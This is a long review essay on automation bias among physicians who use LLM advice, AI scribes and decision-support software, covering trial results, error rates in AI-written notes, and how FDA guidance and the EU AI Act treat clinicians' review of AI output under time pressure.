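Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues ran the main trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians and left the other half's unchanged. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

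Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Syfrah (2025), another site that reproduces registry entries, gives the scoring rules. Participants listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, and earned one point for each plausible diagnosis and each correct finding. The most accurate final diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative earned 9, and suggestions for what to do next earned up to 3. A physician who accepted a wrong diagnosis therefore lost many points even after weighing the evidence well.

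| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, physicians in the second group averaged about 62% on both measures in the cases with errors. So the errors lowered their scores a lot, but they still earned most of the credit for the final diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have read the wrong advice. The effect on those who did read it may have been larger than the averages suggest.

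Both groups had the same time limit, which was probably not tight. It allowed 12.5 minutes per case, and *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with an LLM in a similar American trial averaged less than nine minutes. The registry entry lists time constraints and fatigue among the factors that can worsen automation bias, but the researchers did not test either.

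### Whether the AI was to blame

In a reply in the journal *NEJM AI*, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that any wrong information has this effect. A physician may also follow a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter, which nobody would call automation bias.

The trial cannot settle this objection because it compared wrong AI advice only with right AI advice. Researchers would need a control group that read the same wrong text but believed it came from a colleague. If that group's scores fell just as far, the problem would be wrong information in general. Gaube and colleagues made this comparison with chest X-rays, and wrong advice reduced accuracy regardless of its stated source, which supports the objection. LLMs might still be more persuasive than other sources because they write fluently. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

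A second control group, given no advice, would show how much harm the errors did. As with the ECGs and mammograms, part of the gap between the groups comes from losing the help of correct advice. If physicians working alone would have scored 70% on the three altered cases, 15 of the 23 points between 85% and 62% would be lost help and 8 would be harm. If they would have scored 80%, the harm would be 18 points. In the American trial, the median score was 76% for physicians with an LLM and 74% for those without one. If LLM access also added so little in Pakistan, most of the gap would be harm, but the physicians, cases and training all differed between the two trials.

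A patient who is misdiagnosed because her physician believed an AI is no better off if the physician would have believed a colleague too. But if physicians trust AI no more than other sources, warning them about AI in particular may do little, and they may need to check any diagnosis they are given.

### Suggestions shown and hidden

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI assistant with thirteen family physicians in Madrid. Each physician held 20 voice consultations with a simulated patient played by an LLM. The cases were deliberately difficult. The assistant listened to each conversation and suggested possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, the physician saw these suggestions during the conversation. In the other 120, the assistant still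 produced suggestions, but the physician did not see them.

Physicians more often included the correct diagnosis among the three they could submit when they could see the AI's suggestions (an adjusted 74.6%, against 62.3% when they could not). The table shows how often their first diagnosis matched the AI's leading suggestion. The totals for correct suggestions are the number of consultations minus the number of wrong suggestions.

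| AI's leading suggestion | Matched when shown | Matched when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

Physicians who saw a wrong suggestion from the AI made the same mistake in 29 of 51 consultations. When the suggestion was hidden, physicians still made that mistake 40% of the time. At that rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened anyway, so the AI may have caused about 8. Shared mistakes are common in difficult cases because the wrong diagnosis is often the more plausible one. The assistant also had only the information that the patient gave the physician, so if the physician forgot to ask about a symptom, both lacked that information.

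The difference between 57% and 40% was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with an interval from 3 points fewer matches to 37 points more. The study therefore leaves open whether the wrong suggestions had no effect or a large one.

Based on the published totals, when the AI was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis appears to have been right in 6 of 51 consultations with the AI's suggestion shown and 14 of 47 with it hidden. These figures assume that the physician and the AI were always counted as agreeing when both were right. This comparison was not planned and only 13 physicians took part, but it suggests that showing physicians the wrong diagnoses did some harm.

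Showing physicians the suggestions increased agreement by about as much when the suggestions were wrong (16 points) as when they were right (18 points). Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.7 for physicians who saw the suggestions and about 0.6 for those who did not, because they sometimes knew the diagnosis. Almost all of the first group's modest apparent ability to recognise bad advice may therefore have been diagnostic skill. The same may be true of the sensitivities calculated for the prescribing, ECG and intensive care experiments.

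Cusacovich and colleagues recorded workload but did not control it. The AI seemed to improve accuracy less when a physician had completed more consultations in the previous two hours (P = 0.08), and to improve it more towards the end of the physician's 20 cases (P = 0.12). Both patterns could be due to chance, and neither shows how well physicians resisted wrong suggestions. The participants worked at home, with instructions to find a quiet place where nobody would interrupt them. The assistant made consultations 35 seconds longer on average, which would add about ten minutes to a shift with 17 patients. One author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

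### References that seem to support a wrong answer

Many medical LLMs now cite sources, which should make their answers easier to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology physicians, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an LLM's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. After judging whether each passage supported the LLM's answer, they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

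In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the LLM was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these and switched to a wrong one in 17 (35%). Ordinary inconsistency explains very little of this, because when the physician and the LLM were both right at first, physicians switched to a wrong answer in only 6 of about 473 decisions.

The references made a large difference. Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought that none of the passages supported the LLM's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive passages, and some of these wrong answers may have been more believable even without references. Still, it is worrying that physicians were misled even after they had stopped to assess the evidence. The LLM had chosen the passages, so reading them was not a fully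 independent check.

The design probably limited the damage by making physicians answer first, a form of cognitive forcing. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an LLM when they saw its explanation before forming their own view. An emergency physician who asks a chatbot because she has no answer yet would not have that protection. If she is also in a hurry, she may see that the answer has references but not read them.

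### Training and a traffic light

Two remedies for automation bias are training physicians and changing what they see on the screen. In the first trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice lowered physicians' scores despite 20 hours of training. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether training reduced the effect. The group's trial of LLM access, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also enrolled only trained physicians. To measure the benefit of training, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give both groups the same wrong advice. Even if a course teaches physicians that LLMs make mistakes, it may not help them recognise one about a disease they do not know well.

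*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested an on-screen nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that influences people without removing any options. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half saw only the recommendations, and the other half also saw the nudge.

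The nudge had two parts. The first was a line at the top of the panel giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a red, orange or green light showing confidence in each recommendation. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, three LLMs from different companies each generated a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above this but under 100%, and green if all three ratings were 100%.

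Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points in each. That would be a useful improvement, but the overall score cannot show whether physicians became better at spotting errors or just more suspicious of every recommendation. The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so either could have produced the gain.

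The traffic light may work less well on real errors. In the trial, people had altered the recommendations, and one of the three models rating them was GPT-5.1 itself. An LLM may easily detect an error inserted into its answer, but it is more likely to give a high confidence rating to a mistake of its own. Models from other companies may make the same mistake if they were trained on similar material. The light could then be orange or green beside the errors that physicians find most convincing.

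Physicians also need to interpret the colours carefully. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and the three ratings for a recommendation are 95%, 90% and 70%. The average is 85%, so the light is red, even though the recommendation is probably right. If the ratings are 100%, 100% and 97%, the light is orange. A physician who treats red as "wrong" will reject a lot of good advice. If the light is orange for most patients, physicians may stop noticing it.

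A coloured light takes about a second to read, which gives the nudge one clear advantage on an emergency shift over making physicians answer first. The light could help a busy physician decide which answers to check, but she would still have to check them, and participants in the trial had about 75 minutes for six cases. With three minutes per case instead of twelve, she might see a red light and close the panel without checking anything.

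A stricter alternative is for the software to withhold its answer when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding uncertain answers reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, where people missed a real problem. In a busy department, a physician could easily mistake a missing answer for reassurance, as the prescribing students seem to have done when no alert appeared.

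### Second opinions on real emergency patients

Newer evidence raises the question of how often a physician should overrule an LLM at all. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, compared o1, an LLM that OpenAI released in December 2024, with two experienced physicians. All three read the health records of patients who had come to a Boston emergency department and listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians rated the lists without knowing who had written them, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). The raters could rarely tell the LLM's lists from the physicians'.

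Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial* reports the final results for 76 patients. With only the information available at triage, the LLM o1 identified the exact or a very close diagnosis for 67% of patients, compared with 50% and 55% for the physicians. With more information, o1 reached 82% and the physicians 70% to 79%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The LLM's advantage was therefore largest at triage, when emergency physicians have the least information and the least time.

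No physician in the emergency comparison saw the LLM's answers, so these results do not show that physicians make better decisions with its help. The physicians also read records instead of examining patients, so they could not use a patient's appearance or distress. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency decisions are often more about urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go than about the exact diagnosis.

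The results do mean that disagreement alone is a poor reason to reject the LLM's answer. At triage, o1 was right for more patients than either physician, so when only one of o1 and a given physician was right, it was more often o1. A physician who overruled o1 whenever they disagreed would have been right less often than if she had accepted its answers. To do better than o1, she would need to recognise the cases where she had better grounds for her answer, for example because she had seen that the patient was grey and sweating.

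The LLM missed the diagnosis for a third of patients at triage. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared the urgency levels assigned by seven LLMs with those physicians had assigned to 39,375 patients in a Greek emergency department. The best two LLMs agreed with the physicians in 61.7% of cases. Some of the disagreements may have been the physicians' mistakes, but staff have plenty of reason to keep checking an LLM that disagrees with them on more than a third of patients.

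Evidence from real clinics is reassuring but indirect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had an LLM's help with notes by those who did not. A computer could barely tell the two sets apart, which the researchers took as strong evidence that physicians had not copied the LLM's assessments. However, the comparison does not show what physicians did when the LLM was wrong, and the notes might also look alike if physicians and the LLM usually reached the same conclusions.

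### When errors become rare

The trials by Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the recommendations, far more than a good tool should make. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which an AI for diagnosing lung tissue was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). A physician using a tool with that error rate would see about one error in every 44 answers.

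Rare errors are harder to catch even for a physician who remains fully attentive. If errors are rare, a small doubt about an answer is usually a false alarm, so it makes sense to reject the answer only when the evidence against it is strong. Signal detection theory gives the point at which a careful person should reject advice. She compares how likely her observations would be if the advice were wrong with how likely they would be if it were right, and rejects the advice when the first divided by the second is greater than

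((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of rejecting right advice ÷ cost of accepting wrong advice)

where p is the share of advice that is wrong. Suppose accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice. If half of the advice is wrong, the threshold is 0.1, and she should reject advice unless the evidence clearly supports it. If 2% is wrong, the threshold is 4.9, and she should accept advice unless the evidence is clearly against it.

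The table applies this rule to a physician with a sensitivity of 1.5, the figure calculated for the intensive care physicians.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice caught | Errors missed per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 99% | 6 |
| 10% | 25% | 79% | 21 |
| 2% | 4% | 38% | 12 |
| 1% | 1% | 22% | 8 |

In this example, the same physician catches 99% of errors when half of the advice is wrong but 38% when 2% is wrong, though she is just as skilled and careful. Total harm still falls as the AI improves, because she rejects much less good advice. But the drop in her catch rate means that a trial with many planted errors may greatly overstate the share of errors physicians would catch in practice, and that a low catch rate is not in itself evidence of carelessness.

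Real physicians may do worse than this because they may stop checking for errors. A separate AHRQ brief warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently. In the monitoring experiments, people missed more failures when the automation was more reliable. The same could easily happen with LLMs, though none of these trials tested it.

Time pressure would make the problem worse by making it harder to spare time for each check. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always reveals an error if there is one. A physician then spends an average of four minutes checking per error found if half of the answers are wrong, and 100 minutes if 2% are wrong. A physician with a full waiting room could reasonably decide that other patients need those minutes more, and she would then catch almost none of the errors that require a check.

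Testing this directly would take a very large trial. The intensive care experiment included 76 unsafe recommendations. Researchers would need 3,800 cases to include that many at an error rate of 2%, and twice as many cases to compare hurried physicians with unhurried ones. The first trial by Qazi and colleagues had 264 cases.

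## Checking notes written by AI in the emergency department

Language models also draft visit notes, handoffs to ward teams and discharge summaries. The physician who signs a draft has to find any invented or missing facts. A plausible invention reads as fluently as a fact, so she has to compare the draft with the chart or with her fading memory of the patient.

*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) studied ambient documentation tools (AI scribes) in 14 American emergency departments. Clinicians finished AI-assisted notes an average of 21 hours after deciding where the patient should go next, compared with 25 hours for other notes. A few very late notes may inflate both averages, but many patients had probably left before anyone finished checking the draft.

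### Errors in summaries and handoffs

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) tested how well two models from 2023 summarized the notes of 100 patients discharged from a San Francisco emergency department. The notes were typically about 800 words long, and GPT-4's summaries were typically 235 words. Two emergency medicine residents checked each summary against the note. A senior physician then scored the potential harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 (none) to 7 (death).

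| Error | GPT-3.5 summaries affected | GPT-4 summaries affected | Average potential harm, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the note | 36% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Invented (a "hallucination") | 64% | 42% | 0.42 |
| Relevant fact omitted | 50% | 47% | 0.67 |

Only a third of GPT-4's summaries had no errors. Most errors were minor, but three could have caused permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the emergency stroke protocol, and another left out a measurement of eye pressure. The third error was attributing a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine.

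That invention filled a gap where the hospital had removed text to protect the patient's privacy, as did 15 of the 48 inventions that the reviewers classified. The 42% therefore probably overstates how often GPT-4 would invent facts when summarizing a complete note. Another 11 inventions described specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged, so a patient who believed the summary could wait for an appointment that did not exist.

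Newer models seem to hallucinate much less but still omit information. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists a 2026 evaluation by Grolleau and colleagues in which Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 2 hallucinations and 25 omissions in 100 clinical summaries. In a 2025 evaluation by Song and colleagues, a smaller model produced 1 hallucination and 6 omissions in 50 notes. These rates cannot be compared directly with GPT-4's because the documents and methods differed, but GPT-4 had already improved on GPT-3.5 far more in accuracy than in completeness.

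A low error rate per sentence can still put errors in many notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues in which 1.47% of 12,999 sentences were hallucinated. Clinicians judged 44% of these hallucinations significant enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. If errors occurred independently, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination, and about 12% would contain a significant one.

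In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared AI-written handoffs with physicians' own. Their software used a version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, that they had trained on a New York hospital's records. Three emergency physicians rated both handoffs for 50 patients. The rate of incorrectness was 9.6% for the AI and 2.0% for physicians, and the AI's errors were mostly faulty logic rather than invented information.

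The raters also scored safety from 1 (life-threatening) to 5 (no risk), assuming that nobody would correct the handoff. No handoff received a 1. The AI's handoffs received an overall score of 2 in 11 of 150 ratings, and the physicians' in 1 of 150. But the AI's handoffs scored higher than the physicians' on automated measures of quality, so a hospital that relied on those measures could have missed the problem. Hartman works for Abstractive Health, a clinical software company.

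Physicians' notes are an imperfect standard too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. However, *Respiratory Therapy* reports that a 2026 Veterans Health Administration comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 clinicians found the AI's notes consistently lower in quality.

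### Why missing facts are harder to catch

A false statement gives the physician something specific to check. If a draft mentions follow-up with a rheumatologist, she can ask herself whether she arranged any. To notice an omission, she has to recall what happened, decide what belongs in the note and see that part of it is missing, all without a prompt from the draft. One of GPT-4's summaries left out a concern about a paracetamol overdose, and a summary like that can still read as complete.

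High cognitive load probably makes this worse. A physician who has seen eight patients since the visit may still recognise a false statement about it, but she is less likely to recall a detail without a prompt. This is an inference from how the two checks work, since none of the studies of drafts in this section varied load or time pressure.

Software also misses omissions more often than wrong statements, although fatigue does not affect it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested language models as automatic reviewers of clinical notes. The best one caught 51.3% of clinically wrong statements, with false alarms on 10% of correct texts. It caught only 8.3% of omissions, with a false alarm rate of 6.5%. Its sensitivity (d′) was therefore about 1.3 for wrong statements and 0.1 for omissions, the latter barely better than guessing. The two tests used different texts, so the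 exact gap is uncertain.

Clinicians also disagree about which omissions matter. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions that software had found in 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician considered 141 of them clinically meaningful, but both considered only 71 meaningful. In 24 of the 25 summaries, there was at least one omission that both considered meaningful.

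### The cost of a full check

By a rough calculation, checking a draft can use up the time it saves. At an ordinary reading speed of 238 words a minute, reading one of the San Francisco notes and GPT-4's summary of it would take about 4.4 minutes. Typing a summary of that length at 52 words a minute would take about 4.5 minutes. This comparison somewhat understates the time the AI saves, because a physician also needs time to compose a summary and may have to reread the note first. If she wrote the note herself, she may not need to read all of it to check the summary.

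Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, used the same speeds to estimate how much time a scribe saved on 248 visits in Melbourne. They estimated 10.3 hours of work with the scribe and 17.4 hours without it, a saving of about 103 seconds per note. But they counted review as plain reading, at about 45 seconds per note. If comparing the draft with the chart or the conversation took another 103 seconds, the saving would disappear. The scribe's vendor supplied the software and is listed among the authors' affiliations.

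In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department. When they used an AI scribe, physicians spent 73 fewer seconds per visit on documentation during the shift but 9 more seconds after it. Preiksaitis and colleagues suggest that some physicians put off reviewing drafts until later, when they would remember less of the visit. The saving was smallest in triage, where visits are short and physicians often switch tasks. Physicians chose when to use the scribe and tended to use it for less urgent patients, and the statistical adjustment may not have fully accounted for this.

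Kashiouris and colleagues found no detectable difference in editing time between clinicians' AI-assisted notes and the same clinicians' other notes. The median difference was 10 seconds more with AI, with an interval from one minute less to about a minute and a half more. They excluded the time clinicians spent composing the first version, so the scribe may still have saved time overall.

Evidence on AI-drafted replies to patients is also mixed. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations, which concluded that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than writing the replies themselves. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply in New York, though the time spent reviewing drafts may offset it. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted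 Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), staff used only 19.4% of drafts, and the unused ones gave them more to read.

### Whether physicians catch the errors

The most direct test is an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, 4 of which contained errors. They could edit each draft before "sending" it. On average, they missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts. Only one physician corrected all four, yet 90% said the drafts were trustworthy.

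According to epocrates, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians did not adequately address the errors. If 35% to 45% is the range across the four drafts, 7 to 9 physicians sent each draft unedited, and at least 4 others edited it without adequately addressing the error. An edit is therefore weak evidence that a physician has verified the draft.

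The experiment did not vary time pressure, and the reported results do not include how often physicians made unnecessary changes to the 14 sound drafts, which is needed to calculate sensitivity. No group wrote replies without AI, so it is unclear whether some physicians would have made similar mistakes on their own. Still, the physicians missed most of the errors even though more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong. They might miss a larger share if errors were rarer.

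Emergency clinicians do correct many drafts. In Melbourne they made 872 additions and 271 deletions to the 248 notes. Of the additions, 722 (83%), or about three per note, restored something from the transcript. Some were probably matters of preference, but clinicians evidently noticed many omissions. Akhlaghi and colleagues did not report how many omissions the clinicians overlooked, but they could find out by checking the transcripts for important facts missing from the final notes.

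Without such a comparison, a lack of edits is hard to interpret. BestBETs' *AI-Assisted Documentation in Emergency Medicine* summarises a simulation by Lipinski and colleagues in which emergency physicians took 75 seconds to edit an AI's note and 125 seconds to dictate one. They left 69% of the AI note's sections unchanged. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that minimal editing can mean either an accurate draft or too little scrutiny. Neither Preiksaitis and colleagues nor Kashiouris and colleagues assessed whether the finished notes were accurate. Kashiouris and colleagues add that no large study has established whether AI scribes are consistently accurate in emergency departments.

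### Whether lighter work frees attention

The main argument for accepting this risk is that AI drafting reduces cognitive load and leaves physicians more attention for patients and errors. Many emergency physicians interviewed for ACEP Now's *Ambient AI Scribes Are Coming to an ED Near You* (2026) said scribes made their work easier, even though the scribes saved little time.

The best trial evidence comes from outpatient clinics. Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual method. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, reports that task load fell by 39.9 points with DAX Copilot and 31.7 with Nabla. These are moderate reductions on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 400. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* gives an interval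 of 7.9 to 71.9 points for DAX Copilot, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Kashiouris and colleagues report a much larger drop among emergency clinicians, from 72 to 32 on a 100-point version of the NASA-TLX. But only 25 of 329 clinicians answered before the scribe arrived and 15 afterwards, and the two groups were mostly different people. All 15 were using the scribe, so clinicians who disliked it were probably missing. The result suggests that some users found their work easier, but it is not a reliable estimate of the effect on the whole department.

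Physicians may not use the attention freed by a lower workload to check drafts. In Biro's experiment, physicians missed most of the errors, although 80% said the drafts reduced their cognitive workload. Some may have found the work easier because they checked less, as the prescribing students who missed errors seem to have done. Kashiouris and colleagues suggest that scribes shift mental work from writing to verification, but a total workload score cannot separate the two.

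Some of the attention may go to patients instead. In the same departments, 82% of patients gave the top rating for how well doctors listened with the scribe, compared with 77% without it. If better listening leads to better diagnoses, a scribe could improve care even when some errors remain in the notes. But these studies did not measure diagnostic accuracy. Departments could also use the time saved to see more patients, leaving physicians just as hurried when they review the drafts.

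### Narrowing the search for omissions

Physicians could concentrate on the facts that software most often leaves out. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that these were the patient's social and psychological circumstances, normal findings and reported symptoms. GPT-4's emergency summaries most often left out details of the physical examination. A short checklist based on errors in the department's own AI-written notes would take less time than rereading everything, though it would not help with unusual omissions.

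Software could also list possible omissions for the physician to judge, as *OmitEHR* does, so that she doesn't have to recall each missing fact unaided. On average, at least one of two clinicians considered 5.6 of the ten candidates per summary meaningful, so she would also read four or five that neither did. A shorter list would save time but miss more omissions. Either way, she might assume that anything not on the list was already in the note.

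## What regulators assume about checking AI in a hurry

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assumes that clinicians do not have time to review software's advice when a decision is urgent, so it treats software for urgent decisions as a medical device. The European Union's AI Act requires companies and hospitals to prepare people to oversee AI, whether or not those people are in a hurry. Neither set of rules specifies how much time a review needs or the workload under which companies must test that review.

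### The independent-review condition

In 2016 the US Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of FDA's current guidance, lists the four conditions that software must meet to be exempt:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
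- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Software that fails any of these conditions is a device, and FDA can require the company to get clearance or approval before selling it. AI that reads ECGs or scans fails the first condition, however much time the physician has. The independent-review condition matters most for software that works from the patient's record, such as drug alerts, risk scores and many language model applications.

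The FDA recommends that companies explain in plain language how they developed and tested the software, what data it needs, and what is missing or unusual for the patient. This makes a review possible, but a clinician may still not do one, because the condition concerns only what the software is meant to allow.

Reviewing the basis of a recommendation also doesn't verify it, because verification requires information independent of the software. A physician could read the company's account of its testing, find it convincing and still not know that the advice is wrong for her patient. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who thought a cited passage supported the language model's wrong answer usually abandoned their own correct answer. Software that displays its sources could therefore satisfy the FDA and still mislead the people who read them.

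### What FDA changed in 2026

FDA's September 2022 guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), counted urgency against software for two reasons. FDA held that software for time-critical decisions directs clinicians instead of making recommendations to them, and that clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. It also stated as fact that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users cannot adequately consider other information.

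The only research FDA cited on automation bias was a six-page paper by M. L. Cummings from a 2004 aerospace conference. Its title concerns time-critical decision support, but FDA cited it for the claim that people are more likely to accept a single answer than one from a list. FDA gave no footnote for its sentence about urgency, and it cited no experiment with clinicians.

FDA issued a revision on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 after deleting leftover references to time-critical decisions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA did not ask for public comment first, which they consider unusual for changes of this size. The table compares the two versions.

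| Subject | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software for time-critical decisions | Fails the recommendation and independent-review conditions | Fails the independent-review condition |
| Claim that urgency increases automation bias | Included | Kept |
| Claim that a single answer may cause more automation bias than a list | Included | Dropped |
| Software that gives one recommendation or a risk score | A device | FDA will not enforce device rules if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
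| Alarm for sepsis or stroke | A device | A device |
| Research cited on automation bias | Cummings (2004) | Cummings (2004) |

Lawyers have described the revision differently. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* presents FDA as walking back its concern with automation bias and urgency. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. For software used in urgent decisions, FDA's text supports Covington. FDA removed automation bias and urgency from its discussion of what counts as a recommendation, but still considers both when deciding whether a clinician can review the software's advice.

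The change is larger for software that gives a single answer in less urgent cases. The FDA dropped its claim about single answers without giving new evidence, though the evidence for that claim was already mixed. Lists of suggestions seemed to help doctors reading ECGs but not those treating sepsis.

### Sepsis alerts, chest pain and chatbots

An alarm that searches patients' records for signs of sepsis or stroke remains a device because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision. The new leniency does not apply to it, because software must meet every other condition to qualify and an urgent tool fails the one on independent review. FDA says, for example, that it will not enforce device rules for software that predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but will enforce them for similar software that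 predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

FDA also lists software as a device if it uses ECG reports and blood tests to identify possible heart attacks. The tool that wrongly rated Chester Shermer's chest pain patient as low risk did a similar job, so a company selling one like it would probably need to meet device requirements.

The boundary of "time-critical" is unclear because FDA gives examples but no limit in minutes or hours. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a March briefing for industry, an official said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that software predicting harm within 24 hours does not always fail the independent-review condition. The answer depends on whether the clinician has enough time to consider the basis for the advice, and companies are left to judge how much time is enough.

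FDA's test depends on how urgent the decision is, not on how busy the clinician is. The agency lists drug-interaction warnings among the functions that can be exempt, presumably because a prescriber can usually take a minute to look up a drug. But an emergency physician may see the same warning between interruptions, with several other patients waiting. Software that helps assemble discharge papers can also be exempt, although a physician may review the result at the end of a busy shift.

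Language models make this harder because a physician can ask the same chatbot about a month-old rash or about a patient who is losing consciousness. At the briefing, FDA said that software built on a language model can meet the independent-review condition if it lets clinicians review the basis for its advice. A company might reasonably describe its product as a tool for non-urgent questions, but an emergency physician could still use it for urgent ones.

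Classifying a sepsis alert as a device lets the FDA examine the software before physicians use it, which is sensible if those physicians will catch few of its errors. Physicians still have to deal with the errors that remain, and the classification gives them no more time to check the alert.

### What Article 14 asks of companies and hospitals

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. The Act does not exempt software just because a clinician can review it.

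The Act requires the company that supplies the system (the "provider") to build in oversight measures where technically feasible, or to identify measures for the user's organisation to carry out. For a sepsis alert, the provider might display the temperature, pulse and blood results behind the warning and tell the hospital who should respond.

A hospital that uses the system is a deployer, and its main duties are in Article 26. It must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough staff to allow time for checking, but this is not explicit in the Act.

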